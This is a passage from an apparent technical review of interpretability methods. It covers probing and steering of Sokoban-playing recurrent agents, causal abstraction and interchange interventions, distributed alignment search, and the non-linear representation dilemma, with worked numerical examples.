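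The activations predict the labels much better than the one-square baseline does, but that baseline is weak. It uses only the contents of a single square, while the network's activations at that square can include information from the rest of the board. The 3 by 3 baseline does about twice as well as the one-square baseline. An untrained network would be a stricter comparison, but it would have to process the trained agent's games, because an untrained agent would play differently and produce different labels.

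Another experiment by Bush and colleagues is more convincing on this point. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The network went through 15 ticks of computation during this time, and the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves kept improving. The raw observation cannot explain the improvement, because the board did not change.

### Choosing between similar labels

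The two variables are not symmetrical. For the agent, the label records how it arrives on a square, and for a box, how it leaves. Suppose the agent goes right, right and then down. The label for each square depends on which convention the analyst uses:

| | Start | Second square | Third square | Last square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of arrival | never | right | right | down |
| Direction of departure | right | right | down | never |

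For a whole path the two rows describe the same route, shifted by one square. They are different targets for a probe that reads only one square. Bush and colleagues tried both conventions with one-square probes. Predicting the agent's arrival worked moderately better than predicting its departure, and for boxes, departure worked slightly better than arrival. They had expected this from the rules of the game. When the agent steps right onto a square that holds a box, it pushes the box right, off the same square, so the two better variables describe a single event. (In the board game Othello, a small change of labels makes a bigger difference.)

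Using a coarser variable that recorded only whether the agent would visit a square again raised scores only mildly. This suggests that the network encodes the directions and not just a set of squares.

A third alternative, that the agent stores its plan as a list of its next actions in order, did much worse. Probes for the agent's action one to ten steps ahead read a layer's activations for the entire board and had 10,240 weights, but they did not beat the raw observation by much. Bush and colleagues say that this falsifies the idea that the agent plans with such a list. However, it shows only that no linear probe can read the list well, since the network could store it in another form. The choice of variables matters here because an analyst who had tried only the list might have concluded that this agent does not plan ahead.

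### Steering the agent with probe weights

To find out whether the agent uses the two variables, Bush and colleagues added the probes' weights to the activations for chosen squares:

**g**′ = **g** + **w**ₖ

Here **g** is the list of activations for one square and **w**ₖ is the list of weights for the value the researchers want, such as "never" or "down". They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the activations of the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction where the long route began, until the agent had taken it. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control,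 they repeated everything with random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights sent the agent the long way in roughly 30% of cases on most measures, presumably because disturbing the squares of the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Results also varied widely between sets of random weights. The probe weights did clearly better, though their advantage for boxes in layer 1 was modest.

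When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" part of the intervention and added only the direction, success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, and that it relies more on avoiding certain squares when it plans the agent's path.

The interventions could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent failed all of these unless it had extra time to compute. Adding a suitable direction to the activations let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, although the effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, changing the agent variable worked very well, while changing the box variable did no better than random weights.

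### A second Sokoban agent

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC with the same three layers and three ticks, but for about 2 billion steps. The network received the board as a 10 by 10 image with walls around the edge. They fitted and tested their probes on levels from the "hard" set, which earlier trained networks had failed to solve. They left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming.

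Their box direction variable is the same as that of Bush and colleagues. They describe their agent direction variable as the same too, but it records the direction in which the agent will next leave a square, not the direction in which it arrives. They also added variables, including which box the agent will push next, which target it will fill next, and the network's estimate of future reward, called its value.

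Their method of intervening was more careful. Adding a fixed list of weights may push a score too far or not far enough. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level α:

**h**′ = **h** + **w** · max(0, α − **w**·**h**) / |**w**|²

If the score **w**·**h** is below α, the intervention raises it to α. Otherwise it leaves the score unchanged. For the direction variables, the researchers also set the scores of the other values to zero. They then checked whether the agent's next action, or the box's next move, changed as intended.

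| Variable | F1 | Average effect | Effect in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave the square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the values of a variable instead of averaging over them. Within the table, "next box" is slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction. Both are fairly easy to decode, but changing either has little effect.

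The rates in the best-case column may be higher than the averages more because they allow three attempts than because they exclude foolish moves. The average includes attempts to make the agent do something foolish, such as pushing a box against a wall where it will be stuck, and these attempts tend to fail. To exclude them, the best case tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works without trapping the box. If each attempt independently worked at the average rate, at least one of the three would succeed 87% of the time for boxes and 20% of the time for the agent's direction, which is close to the reported figures.

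The value was the easiest variable to decode. A probe that read the whole board explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation in value, depending on the layer. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that this reveals a separate evaluation of plans. Averaging the activations over all squares before probing worked almost as well, so the probe was probably counting the squares the agent was going to visit. The agent receives a small penalty for each step, so that count nearly determines the value. The researchers also looked for separate values for competing plans and found none.

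Another variable, whether the agent is currently walking in a circle, was almost undecodable even though it describes something the agent does. The agent sometimes circles near the start of a level without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this gives it time to compute. The plans they decoded from the box variable improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. But a probe for circling had an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for always giving the same answer, so the network does not seem to encode this variable.

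### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that a simple probe can predict where boxes will go, that the predictions improve as the network computes for longer, and that changing the box variable changes what the agent does. They seem to disagree about the agent's own path. Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent in more than 90% of cases, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found an average effect of 7.1%.

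The labels are one possible reason, since the first study used arrivals and the second departures, but the interventions differed in more important ways. Bush and colleagues changed every square of the short route at every step, in levels where the agent had a clear choice between two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent stood, in difficult levels, so the activations for the other squares still contained the old plan. The first study had found that giving a direction without marking other squares "never" is much less effective at changing the agent's path.

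Interventions also worked better in simpler levels in the second study. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave their agent two equally good paths, intervening on the variable for its direction reliably decided which one it took. In levels with many possible paths, the box variable guided the agent more effectively than the direction variable did. They conclude that the agent follows its plan for the boxes when it can and uses the plan for its own movements as a secondary guide.

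They also contrast their hard levels with the "toy levels" on which they say Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes. But Bush and colleagues used toy levels only for their interventions and tested the probes on ordinary levels, although these were easier than the hard set.

### What the network's own parts showed

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed the network from the 2024 study. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty tracked the future movement of boxes in a particular direction, ten did the same for the agent, and 29 combined several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Another 16 marked objects or the immediate next action, and they recognised no pattern in the remaining 21.

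The direction variables were close to the network's own units. In a box channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The agent channels likewise show which way the agent leaves a square, which matches the labels in the 2024 study. This doesn't show that Bush and colleagues chose the wrong convention, because they studied a separately trained network.

To test the role of the path channels, the researchers erased what each one had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels erased does not fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

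However, the labels described only the next push off each square, and two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network can handle both crossings because it has separate channels for the short and the long term. Short-term channels predict moves well up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels do so for later moves. After the first box has passed, the direction for the second moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one. A probe for the next push can score very well without revealing the separate channels or this transfer between them.

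Reading the channels directly also let the researchers study how the network builds a plan. The weights that connect the channels extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The researchers used this account to improve the agent by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let it solve a 40 by 40 level although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

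This also helps to explain the 2024 results on value. The numbers in the path channels act a little like values, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it, but they do not record its length. The network tends to choose short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target. An analyst who looked for a numerical value for each plan, with a deduction for every step, was looking for a variable that the network apparently does not use.

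The probes had another weakness. They gave weight to the path channels but also to channels that merely varied along with them. That does no harm to prediction. It matters when a researcher uses the same weights to intervene, because part of the change then goes to channels that do not carry the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the old probes with interventions on the channels themselves, using the best-case measure:

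| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box direction, with probe weights | 82.5% |
| Box direction, in the channels | 86.3% |
| Agent direction, with probe weights | 20.7% |
| Agent direction, in the channels | 53.2% |
| Next action, in the channels nearest the output | 99.7% |

The improvement is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the agent, so the weak agent effect in the 2024 study was partly due to the probe. Some of the improvement may also come from easier levels, because the probe figures come from the 2024 study, which used the hard set, while the later work used medium levels unless otherwise stated. The agent channels still score lower than the box channels because they affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. The 99.7% for the next action is the least informative result in the table,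 since those channels feed directly into the agent's choice of move.

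## How can one tell whether an agent computes with the variable?

In the Sokoban interventions, the researchers tried to cause a particular change in behaviour and counted how often they succeeded. A stricter test is to predict what the agent should do after any change to the variable, including changes that should make no difference. In causal abstraction, the analyst derives these predictions from a small causal model of how the agent might solve its task. The analyst specifies which activations stand for which variable in the model, then checks whether interventions on the network have the predicted effects.

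### A small model of a network

The usual example is a puzzle that psychologists have used to study reasoning about relations, the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal:

*y* = ((*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄))

For example, (a, a, b, b) and (a, b, c, d) give true, while (a, b, c, c) gives false. An obvious high-level model computes two intermediate variables, "left pair equal" and "right pair equal", and then checks whether they have the same value.

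Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, built a network by hand that solves the task this way for three shapes. Each shape enters the network as two numbers. In the first layer, four neurons record how the left two shapes differ, and another four do the same for the right pair. If the left shapes are equal, their four neurons are all zero. If not, the neurons show one of six patterns, one for each ordered pair of different shapes. Write *A* for the sum of the left four neurons and *C* for the sum of the right four. The later layers compute

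|*A* − *C*| − (1 − ε)(*A* + *C*)

where ε is a small positive number. The result is above zero only when exactly one of *A* and *C* is zero, so its sign gives the answer.

An alignment map, written τ, translates this network into the high-level model. Four zeros on the left become "left pair equal", and any of the six other patterns becomes "left pair unequal". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every map of this type is a combination of ignoring some neurons, grouping others into variables, and merging values. The map therefore includes the analyst's choices about which variables to use and how fine to make them.

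The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

τ(*Net*(**x**; **i**)) = *Model*(τ(**x**); τ(**i**))

*Net*(**x**; **i**) is everything the network computes on input **x** while intervention **i** holds some activations fixed. On the right side of the equation, τ translates the input and the intervention, and the model then computes the consequences. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that τ can translate.

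A probe can decode a variable that the agent does not compute with. For example, a probe could read the first shape from the six patterns, but the later layers use only the sum *A*, and the answer depends only on whether *A* is zero.

### Swapping activations between inputs

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activation patterns mean "equal". The analyst can avoid guessing by using values that the network produces. In an interchange intervention, the analyst runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then replaces some of the base's activations with the source's and lets the network finish its computation.

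In the base (a, a, b, c), the left pair is equal and the right pair is not, so *y* is false. In the source (d, e, f, f), the left pair is unequal. Copying the value of "left pair equal" from the source into the base makes both pairs count as unequal, so the high-level model predicts that *y* becomes true. If the analyst has found the activations that encode this variable, copying them from the source into the base should change the network's answer in the same way.

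Other hypotheses about what the same activations represent lead to different predictions. For example, the activations might represent the identity of the first object, or only the final answer. The table shows what should happen to the base (a, a, b, c) in each case.

| What the copied activations stand for | Source (d, e, f, f) | Source (a, e, f, f) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair is equal | true | true |
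| The first object | true | false |
| The final answer | false | false |

The first source rules out one of the two rivals but not the other. Replacing the first object with d turns the base into (d, a, b, c), in which both pairs are unequal, so *y* also becomes true. The second source distinguishes them, because its first object is a and copying it leaves the base unchanged. An experiment therefore has to include inputs on which the rival variables lead to different predictions.

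Few trained networks pass every such test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps whose result the model predicts correctly:

IIA = (1 / *N*²) Σ 1[network's answer after the swap = model's answer after the swap]

The sum runs over all pairs of a base and a source from *N* inputs, and 1[…] is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers use a sample of the pairs.

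The score needs a baseline. If half of the sources have the same value of "left pair equal" as the base, half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Swapping activations that have no effect on the answer will then score 50%. For an agent, the baseline can be much higher. If the key-and-door agent holds the key at most moments, most swaps of "has key" should change nothing, so swapping irrelevant activations will score well.

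An average can also hide a consistent failure, since a model that is 95% accurate might be wrong about every swap of one rare type. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) proposed a measure that would reveal such a failure because it takes the largest error over all interventions. Researchers can also split the inputs to find where an interpretation holds.

### When no neuron stands for the variable

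In the hand-built network, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two neurons that computes whether two inputs are both true. Suppose the inputs are "has key" (*k*) and "beside the door" (*d*), each 1 or 0, and the network decides whether to open the door. With rounded weights, the neurons are

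*h*₁ = 0.94*k* − 0.34*d*

*h*₂ = 0.34*k* + 0.94*d*

and the agent opens the door if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Now suppose the agent is beside the door in both the base and the source, but has the key only in the source. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) in the base and (0.60, 1.28) in the source. Copying "has key" from the source should make the agent open the door. But copying *h*₁ alone gives a sum of only 1.54, and copying *h*₂ alone gives 0.94, so the door stays shut in both cases. An analyst who tests single neurons will conclude that the network doesn't compute with "has key".

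The conclusion is wrong because the two neurons together contain both variables, at an angle of 20 degrees to the neurons' own axes. Rotating the activations recovers them:

*k* = 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂

*d* = −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂

If the analyst changes *k* from 0 to 1 in these coordinates and rotates back, the activations become (0.60, 1.28) and the agent opens the door. (A single successful swap would not have settled the matter either. If the source is an agent that has the key but is away from the door, copying *h*₁ alone happens to open the door too.)

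In a real network, the analyst doesn't know the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns it by gradient descent. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations of one layer for each.
2. Multiply both lists of activations by a rotation matrix **R**.
3. Replace a fixed number of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
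4. Multiply by **R**⁻¹ to rotate back, and let the network compute its answer.
5. Adjust **R** so that the high-level model's predicted answer becomes more probable.

This training changes only **R**, not the network's weights. The analyst still has to choose the variables, the layer and the number of coordinates to swap.

### Results by variable and layer

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on the hierarchical equality task until they answered every test input correctly. They then ran distributed alignment search for three high-level models. The first has variables for both pairs. The second has a variable only for the left pair and compares the right pair in the last step. The third has a variable for the identity of the first object. All three models solve the task perfectly, so the network's ordinary answers can't distinguish them. The table gives the highest interchange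 intervention accuracy in each layer across six combinations of network size and number of swapped coordinates.

| Variables in the high-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pair equal, right pair equal | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Left pair equal | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% |

Guessing would score about 50%, because the researchers balanced the two answers. In the first layer, the networks treat the relations almost exactly as the high-level model predicts, while the identity of the first object scores no better than guessing. The scores for the relations fall in later layers, presumably because the networks have begun to combine the relations into an answer. An analyst who tested only layer 3 might have concluded that the networks never compare the pairs.

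The first two rows also show that more than one description can get a high score. The model with only the left pair scores nearly as well as the model with both, because it describes the same computation in less detail.

The search without rotations did much worse. For the model with both pairs, its best accuracy in layer 1 was 60%. But it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons, and there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, so it could have missed a better group. The results for distributed alignment search are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to fit the rotation.

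A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained BERT, the language network mentioned earlier, to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. The high-level model has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. In layer 9, its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

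This could mean that BERT computes the relation between the two words and stores the result, or that it stores the words themselves, since copying both words also copies their relation. To check, the researchers kept the rotation for the word relation and learned a second rotation inside the part of the activations it had identified, looking for a smaller part that represented the identity of a single word. They found one, with an accuracy of up to 98%, so layer 9 seems to store the two words. In the equality networks, the same test for the first object scored about 50%, so those networks had replaced the objects with the relation between them. Interchange interventions on the coarser variable alone would not have revealed this difference, so it is useful to test for a finer variable inside one that passes.

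The method searches for activations that behave like the chosen variable, so it might find some that do so by chance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which solve the equality task no better than chance. In small networks, the search could not raise the accuracy. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input of 16 numbers, the accuracy rose. The researchers conclude that the method cannot construct new behaviour from random structure. The results from small networks support this conclusion better than those from large ones, and non-linear alignment maps give a search even more freedom to find chance matches.

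### The same effect however it is brought about

In the hand-built network, six different patterns stand for "left pair unequal". The variable works because the network gives the same answer whichever of the six an intervention produces. In general, setting a good high-level variable to a value should have the same effect however the system realises that value.

Total cholesterol, described earlier as too coarse a variable, fails this test. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives a hypothetical numerical example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers measure only the total.

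| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A treatment that sets the total to "medium" gives a probability of 10% or 80%, depending on which type it raises. The rate in the example's whole population is about 48%, so the treatment might do a great deal of good or harm. A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would produce a single figure for the drug tested, with no sign that another drug with the same effect on the total would give a different result.

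Spirtes and Scheines also change the numbers so that the two ways of reaching "medium" both give a 30% probability of heart disease. Total cholesterol is then a good variable for predicting heart disease. It is still a bad variable for predicting another illness in their example, which depends only on HDL and has a probability of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. So whether a variable is suitable depends on which effects the analyst wants to predict. A variable might reliably predict a trained agent's next action but not where the agent will be ten steps later.

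Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, made the criterion precise with the idea of an exact transformation. It needs two maps. One, τ, translates the states of the detailed system into values of the high-level variables. The other, ω, translates interventions. The high-level model is an exact transformation if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

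*P*(τ(*X*) | do(*i*)) = *P*(*Y* | do(ω(*i*)))

where *X* is the state of the detailed system, *Y* is the state of the high-level model, and "do" marks an intervention. Every permitted high-level intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, and if one detailed intervention extends another, their translations must be related in the same way.

Total cholesterol fails because ω maps both "HDL high, LDL low" and "HDL low, LDL high" to the same intervention, "total medium". The left-hand side is 10% in one case and 80% in the other, but the right-hand side must be the same in both. The conflict would disappear if the only permitted interventions were drugs that raise LDL. A variable is therefore suitable only relative to a set of interventions. For interchange interventions, that set consists of the swaps between inputs that the experimenter includes.

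Rubenstein and colleagues say there is no such thing as a correct model, and they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a system. Their definition of an exact transformation is also too permissive for some purposes. Suppose neuron A in the key-and-door agent records whether the key has gone from its corner, neuron B copies A, and only A affects what the agent does. An analyst reads "has key" from B. If the permitted interventions change only A, the analyst may translate "set A to 1" as "set has key to true". B then copies the new value and the agent behaves as predicted, so the high-level model meets the definition even though the agent's behavior doesn't depend on B.

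Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, closed this loophole by letting the map between states determine the map between interventions. Under their definition, a change to the network counts as setting "has key" to true only if the network states compatible with that change map to exactly the high-level states in which "has key" is true. Setting A to 1 doesn't qualify, because it leaves B unspecified. Setting B to 1 qualifies but has no effect on the agent, so the high-level model correctly fails the test.

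They then add two requirements. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the high-level model must have a counterpart in the detailed system, so an analyst cannot leave out the ones that don't fit. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable must also have its own, non-overlapping group of low-level variables. The hand-built equality network meets this condition. The network with two neurons does not, because each variable depends on both neurons, but it does once the analyst has rotated the activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues fit distributed alignment search into the theory by treating the rotation as a reversible change of variables and then looking for a constructive abstraction.

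Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of their paper, disputes this with a system in which one variable determines how the others are shuffled among several places, but it does not prove that no other map would work. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also claims to have counterexamples. The question has some practical importance. If a network stored "has key" in different neurons depending on the colour of the walls, an analyst looking for a fixed group of neurons that stood for it would not find one.

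### Edits that have to last

Unlike the equality networks, which give a single answer, an agent acts repeatedly, so a changed activation might alter its next action and then have no further effect. Suppose a researcher sets "has key" to true in an agent that does not hold the key. The agent may take one step towards the door, see that the key is still in its corner, and turn back. Whether this counts against the variable depends on the high-level model. If the agent in that model reads "has key" from each new observation, the change should affect only one action. If it remembers picking up the key, the change should last. The high-level model of an agent therefore has to specify how each variable carries over from one moment to the next.

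In the Sokoban interventions, Bush and colleagues renewed their changes at every step, so their results do not show whether the agent would have kept to the new route if the changes had stopped.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, made a single change to a recurrent world model and then let it run without further changes. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next but does not choose actions. This one observes two discs that move around a walled arena and collide, and it summarises its observations in 192 numbers. Liu and Chen wanted to change one component of one disc's velocity at step 7, so that the network would predict the next 12 steps as if the disc had that velocity, without any new observations.

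They first checked that the network could do this when it saw the altered velocity in its input. If it had failed, they could have learned nothing about its internal variables from an unsuccessful edit. Next, they recorded how the 192 numbers changed in 1,024 such cases and found the few directions that accounted for most of the change. They then fitted a linear map that takes the current state of the discs and the desired change of velocity, and calculates how far to move in each direction. With this map, they could make the edit without first running the network on the altered input.

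One or two directions were not enough. Four was the smallest number the researchers tried that passed their tests in at least two of three networks, on paths both with and without collisions. They then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks. Two passed. The third did well on paths with collisions but failed on paths without them, where only 71% of its edits met all the criteria. Random changes of the same size failed in all three networks, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time did not produce the intended course. The same four directions could also change both components of a disc's velocity at once, although the researchers had fitted them to changes in one component.

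Without these controls, Liu and Chen could have reported that they had successfully edited a disc's position. The edited networks predicted the later course well enough to pass the basic test, but so did networks with a random change and networks with no change. The shifts in position were presumably too small to make a difference the test could detect.

A researcher can use the four directions to insert a change of velocity, but none of them needs to correspond to a particular physical quantity, so the experiment does not show that the network describes the discs with four variables. After a single step, only about 2 to 3% of the edit's direct effect, by the researchers' measure, remained within the four directions, and the rest had spread to other parts of the 192 numbers. The experiment also used only one network design and a simple world with no randomness and no actions for the network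 to take into account. It is harder to tell whether one edit can redirect an agent that keeps acting and observing, because each new observation may contradict the edit.

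## Can interventions be made to support any choice of variables?

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations, which are linear alignment maps. The definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, with which an analyst can find variables that no rotation would reveal. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, an analyst who places no limit on the alignment map can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves the same task.

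An algorithm here means a high-level causal model, and it can be a very odd one. For the key-and-door agent, a correct algorithm could first compute the pointless variable from an earlier section, "either the key is gone or the walls are red, but not both", and then use the wall colour to work out whether the agent has the key. If the agent's network meets the assumptions, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out exactly as this algorithm predicts.

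### A map that contains the answers

The theorem assumes that:

- it is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input
- in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the network to give it, without a tie
- the network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer
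- the network gives the right answer for every input

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for modern networks. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They concede that the third can fail in language models, which may be unable to produce certain words, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof relies on the fact that a network uses only a tiny part of its possible activations. Suppose input 17 shows the key-and-door agent beside the door without the key, in a blue room. Input 42 shows it somewhere else with the key, also in a blue room. The map first gives each input's activations new coordinates, so that any single coordinate identifies the input. With two coordinates, these could be (17, 17) and (42, 42). The analyst then declares that the first coordinate stands for the pointless variable.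 In ordinary runs this is always correct, because the input determines the variable's value.

Copying the first coordinate from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17), a combination that no input produces. To complete the intervention, the analyst has to convert this combination back into activations, and nothing so far determines which ones. The odd algorithm predicts that the agent will open the door, so the map can send (42, 17) to any unused activations that make the network open the door. It can handle every other swap the same way. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist. Small enough changes to them leave the network's answer the same, so there are always more suitable activations than swaps, and each swap can have its own. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry information forward.

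Every swap succeeds because the map already contains the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### What learned maps can do

To see what happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and trained it the way distributed alignment search trains its rotation. They measured interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

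They began with the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, scores declined from the first layer to the third, as in the original experiments. With the non-linear map, scores were nearly perfect in all three layers, so they no longer gave evidence about where the network compares the pairs. The most complex map also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

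The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, whether the person named first is also the giver. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first. Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with Pythia, a family of language models downloadable at many stages of training. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million do not.

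With the non-linear map, the alignment was nearly perfect for randomly initialised models of all four sizes. It also worked for the two small trained models that cannot do the task, though less well than for their randomly initialised versions. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training the activations of small models become too similar for the map to extract the necessary information. When they repeated the experiment on five separately trained versions of the largest model, the alignment failed for one, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

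A random network has not learned who gives the mango to whom, but its activations still contain the words of the sentence. The map can learn to recognise the pattern in those words and produce activations that lead the network to the right name, even though the map is solving the task. Powerful probes can similarly solve a task themselves. Intervening on the activations does not remove this problem, because a complex map can also learn which changes will have the desired effect.

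### A variable that resisted

In the equality task, however, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored about 50% with single neurons, with rotations and with the non-linear map. The theorem seems to imply that this algorithm could be aligned too.

Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their map. The map could memorise a small set, getting more than 99% of 1,000 training examples right, but with 1.28 million training examples it never got more than 55% right. They also checked whether the networks had lost the information about the first object's identity. No two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations, so the information was still there in principle.

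It was very hard to extract, though. Before the first layer, the closest inputs with the same two relations were about 0.085 apart, and the closest inputs that differed in a relation were about 0.16 apart. By the third layer, these distances had shrunk to about 0.0003 and 0.015. The network had pushed together inputs with the same relations, so a map would have to make extremely fine distinctions to identify which objects they contained.

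This qualifies the earlier conclusion that the networks had replaced the objects with the relations between them. Some information about the objects remains, but it is so weak that the later layers probably make little use of it. Analysts also cannot rely on such failures to prevent false findings, because a larger map might have succeeded, and they cannot know in advance which variables a given map is too small to support.

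### When a patch works through an unused path

Rotations can also mislead an analyst. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" in which changing part of the activations has the predicted effect, but does so by activating a parallel path that does not normally carry the variable.

For example, suppose the key-and-door agent is beside the door. Neuron *A* is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if not, but no later layer uses it. Neuron *B* is always 0 in ordinary play, although later layers would respond if it changed. Neuron *C* also records whether the agent has the key, and the agent relies on this one. The agent opens the door if *C* + 2*B* is above 0.5.

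An analyst who doesn't know about *C* looks for "has key" in *A* and *B*. Rotating these two neurons by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, one proportional to *A* + *B* and the other to *A* − *B*. The analyst copies only the first coordinate from a source with the key into a base without it. *A* + *B* rises from 0 to 1 while *A* − *B* stays at 0, so both neurons become 0.5 and the door opens.

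| What the analyst copies | *A* | *B* | *C* | *C* + 2*B* | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays shut |
| *A* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays shut |
| *B* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays shut |
| Both *A* and *B* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays shut |
| Only the sum *A* + *B* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | opens |
| *C* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | opens |

The swap also works in the other direction. Copying the sum from a source without the key into a base with the key makes *B* equal to −0.5, so *C* + 2*B* falls to 0 and the door stays shut. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, and distributed alignment search could easily select this rotation. One warning sign is that copying both neurons completely has no effect, although copying part of what they contain does.

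Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) published a reply. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, they argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the original paper and the reply.)

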